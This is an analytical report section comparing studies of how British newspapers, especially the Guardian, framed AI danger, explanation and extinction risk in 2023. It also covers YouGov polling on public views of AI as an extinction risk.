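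*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask for a halt, and the blogger TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributed their success partly to this choice. People could sign if they thought that governments should be ready to act, even if they thought it was too early to do so or disagreed about the dangers. The 2023 letter had committed its supporters to an immediate stop and to talk of losing control of civilisation, which many of them did not believe in.

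## How did British newspapers frame AI in these months?

Danger was the most common theme in British headlines about AI in the first five months of 2023, but it accounted for only a little over a third of them. In the Guardian, headlines that explained AI slightly outnumbered those about danger. Other researchers, who studied whole articles from the same period in different databases, agree that coverage grew enormously after ChatGPT's launch. They disagree about how alarmed its tone was, partly because they counted different things.

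### Coverage before ChatGPT

The Guardian had been writing about the risks of AI for years. Nguyen and Hekman's *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022) used software to analyse 3,098 articles published between 2010 and May 2021 in the Guardian, the New York Times and the technology outlets Wired and Gizmodo. Coverage grew sharply in the mid-2010s, peaked in 2018 and became more critical over time. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cyber-attacks and false information. Biased data came up most often. The Guardian's average tone was close to neutral, though slightly more negative than the technology outlets'.

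These four risks are mostly present harms, and the software did not search for talk of extinction. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a newspaper archive for the phrase "existential risk" together with AI and found about 200 items in the British press, the earliest from 2007. In a 2016 Guardian article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared people facing superintelligent machines to children playing with a bomb. Nerlich's search was informal, but it shows that Guardian readers could have met the idea of existential risk long before the pause letter.

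### The headlines of early 2023

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, searched a newspaper database for headlines containing terms such as "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Bard" (Google's chatbot). They kept 671 headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023, read them and sorted them into six themes. They put 248 (37%) under "impending danger" and 173 (26%) under explanation, which covered product updates and basic guides. Another 89 (13%) described benefits, and 77 (11%) described failures or misuse.

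| Outlet group | Headlines, January to May | Headlines in March | Danger | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent | 167 | 28 | 33% | 33% |
| The Telegraph | 132 | 31 | 34% | 26% |
| The Times | 109 | 20 | 47% | 19% |
| The Guardian | 97 | 19 | 32% | 37% |
| Daily Star | 42 | 9 | 50% | 10% |
| Daily Mail | 31 | 5 | 29% | 32% |
| All others | 92 | 15 | 40% | 15% |

Of the Guardian's 97 headlines, 31 were about danger and 36 explained something, the highest share of explanation in any group. Only the Daily Mail had a lower share of danger headlines, and its total was very small. The Guardian also had the lowest share of headlines about benefits, with five.

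Roe and Perkins found no difference by political leaning in how newspapers used the danger theme. Their figures support this, since the Times and the Telegraph, both on the right, differed more from each other than the Telegraph did from the Guardian. They also suggested that the Guardian leaned towards ethical issues, citing its many headlines about failures and misuse. This is less convincing, since the Guardian's share of such headlines was 14%, against 19% at the Independent and 23% at the Daily Mail.

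Roe and Perkins cite an earlier study of 760 British articles that found a clearer political split in 2018. Left-leaning newspapers wrote more about discrimination and privacy, and right-leaning ones more about economics and national security. Roe and Perkins thought they might have missed such a split because their sample was smaller and covered only a few months. Using only headlines may also have hidden it, because two newspapers can put similar headlines on very different articles.

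The danger theme was also broad. It included a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and one in the Independent about Elon Musk's fear of "annihilation", so the 37% is not the share of headlines about extinction.

### What changed in the articles themselves

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, looked beyond headlines. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the Guardian, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. A program labelled every sentence that mentioned AI with "semantic frames". These are types of situation with set roles, and are much narrower than the frame of a whole news article.

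One of the researchers' examples is the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The word "warning" triggers the Warning frame, in which "artists" are the speaker and the use of AI-generated images is the topic. They chose 19 frames connected with danger, including Weapon and Theft, and counted the articles that contained at least one.

The share of articles with a danger frame rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it, while the average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. The paper's abstract calls this a tenfold increase, but these averages give about sixfold. The number of articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month to about 380, mainly because the sites published more about AI and only slightly because a larger share of the articles used that frame.

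An article could count as using a danger frame even if AI was not the danger, for example if it described software that helps police catch thieves. Two annotators therefore read 400 of the sentences, half from each period, and judged AI's role in each. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. These increases are better evidence of a change in tone than the seven-point rise in the main figure. Much of the change came from references to particular kinds of misuse, such as fraud, while vague references to AI's dangers roughly doubled. Artificial general intelligence appeared in about 1.9% of articles in both periods.

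The study gives no separate danger figure for the Guardian. Only five of the sites studied were British, and the researchers left out sites that require a subscription. They also found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth.

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) give separate results for the Guardian. They collected 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries over the same twelve months. They scored each for "AI anxiety", their term for the impression that AI is an alien force independent of humans. The score combined nine features, including verbs that treat AI as a person, words about the future, and mentions of AI replacing people or escaping their control.

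Sanguinetti and Palomo scored headlines from ten newspapers, and the Guardian had the second-highest score, behind the Manchester Evening News. Its score fell by 6.23% after ChatGPT's launch, while the overall score for the ten newspapers rose by 10.59%. A high score is weak evidence of alarm, because a headline also gained points for asking a question, addressing the reader or naming no particular person or place. Sanguinetti and Palomo linked the Guardian's result partly to its international readership and its wish to attract clicks. They found that positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones across the ten, though by less than before.

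### How much of the coverage was about extinction?

In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) looked specifically at existential risk. She searched British newspapers from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 for articles that combined AI with words such as "extinction", "apocalypse" and "rogue", and kept 196 relevant articles from 33 newspapers. The Guardian published 30 of them, just behind the Daily Mail with 32 and the Independent with 31. The Times had 19 and the Telegraph 14.

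The Guardian printed about five articles a month that mentioned existential risk, more than most of its competitors. But most of the 196 articles mentioned it only in passing, and some writers rejected the idea.

Horváthová read only five articles closely, choosing them for their variety. The Guardian article was a comment piece of 15 May in which the novelist Stephen Marche called the talk of extinction a distraction. The Daily Mail article appeared on 29 March, the day the pause letter became public, and used words such as "sinister" and "monstrous". One article from each newspaper is too few to establish a contrast between them. The readings also depend heavily on the judgement of Horváthová, who openly opposed the focus on distant catastrophe.

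All five articles spent little space on how AI might cause extinction. They mostly quoted a warning from someone influential and then turned to another subject, so a reader could have seen many such warnings without learning the argument for them.

Later studies suggest that extinction was one of several prominent worries. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) examined 240 British articles, published from 13 March to the end of 2023, on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The two main concerns were misinformation and the threat to humanity. Writers mentioned concerns more often than benefits but used more positive words than negative ones. The most common theme, in 63.8% of the articles, was that the technology was revolutionary. These figures come from counting words, and Graves-Sandriman read only 20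 of the articles in depth.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to classify the harms reported by news sites in six countries. Of the British articles, 38.0% covered deliberate misuse, 36.8% social, economic or environmental damage, and 21.2% discrimination or toxic content. An article could belong to more than one group. Fewer than a fifth covered failures and dangerous abilities of AI systems, the group that includes extinction.

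This counts against the fear that talk of extinction would push present harms out of the news. But the sample left out articles behind paywalls, and the figures are averaged over almost three years, so extinction could still have dominated coverage for a few weeks in 2023.

Researchers also disagree about whether the press exaggerated. Roe and Perkins thought that headlines were often sensational. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers. The study rejected the common claim that journalists had simply hyped AI, and found plenty of doubt and conflict in the coverage. It also found that journalists treated AI's arrival as inevitable, which João Magalhães, one of its authors, thought served the interests of large technology companies. The study included no British newspapers, so it does not contradict Roe and Perkins's count.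 But it identified an assumption that their themes could not capture, since a journalist can warn about AI while taking it for granted that companies will build it.

### Why March is hard to separate

None of these studies isolates March or the pause letter. Roe and Perkins come closest because they counted headlines by month. They found 19 in the Guardian in March, compared with 21 in February and 29 in May. Across all outlets, they found 127 in March, 133 in February and 195 in May. Neither GPT-4 nor the letter produced a visible jump in the monthly total, perhaps because the new chatbots from Google and Microsoft were large stories in February.

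Roe and Perkins did not divide their themes by month, however, so the 31 Guardian headlines about danger could include all 19 from March or none of them. Some headlines would also have been hard to classify. Alex Hern's headline about the letter, for example, mentions a call for a pause but no harm.

The figure of 19 is also probably too low. Sanguinetti and Palomo's results imply about 266 Guardian headlines on AI in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, while Roe and Perkins found 97 in five of those months. One extra month cannot explain that gap, so it must come mainly from differences in databases and search terms. On either count, the Guardian published many more articles about AI in March than the handful other writers cited.

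Totals for the whole period give extra weight to later events. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google and warned of existential risk. On 30 May, industry leaders published their statement on extinction. Horváthová's count peaked in May, as did Roe and Perkins's overall count and their count for the Guardian. Roe and Perkins write that six of their seven outlet groups peaked in May, but their table shows a clear May peak for only four. The Times and the group of smaller newspapers peaked in April, and the Daily Mail had the same number in both months.

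Sanguinetti and Palomo reported that anxiety scores for newspaper headlines began to fall in March. This seems to suggest that the letter did not make headlines more alarming, but the scores were averages for groups of newspapers in five countries, so the Guardian's could easily have risen.

### What readers and the public thought

Stories about AI disaster seem to have attracted Guardian readers. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes a mid-2023 tweet in which Steve Rose, who wrote for the Guardian, said that "AI worst case scenarios" had drawn five times as many readers as "AI best case scenarios". Rose later deleted the tweet. A comparison of two items proves little about readers in general, but it illustrates why an editor might prefer a frightening headline.

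More Britons also came to see AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Shortly after the industry leaders' statement, YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes, and 17% chose AI, up from 7% in February 2022 and 5% in 2016. AI remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). People were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

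YouGov attributed the rise to warnings in the news, which is plausible but hard to test. More than a year had passed since the previous survey, and many people had tried ChatGPT in that time. The timing also makes it impossible to separate the effect of the March letter from that of the May warnings.

Only 17% of people said their first thoughts about AI concerned an apocalypse, while 52% thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. Most people (68%) had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.
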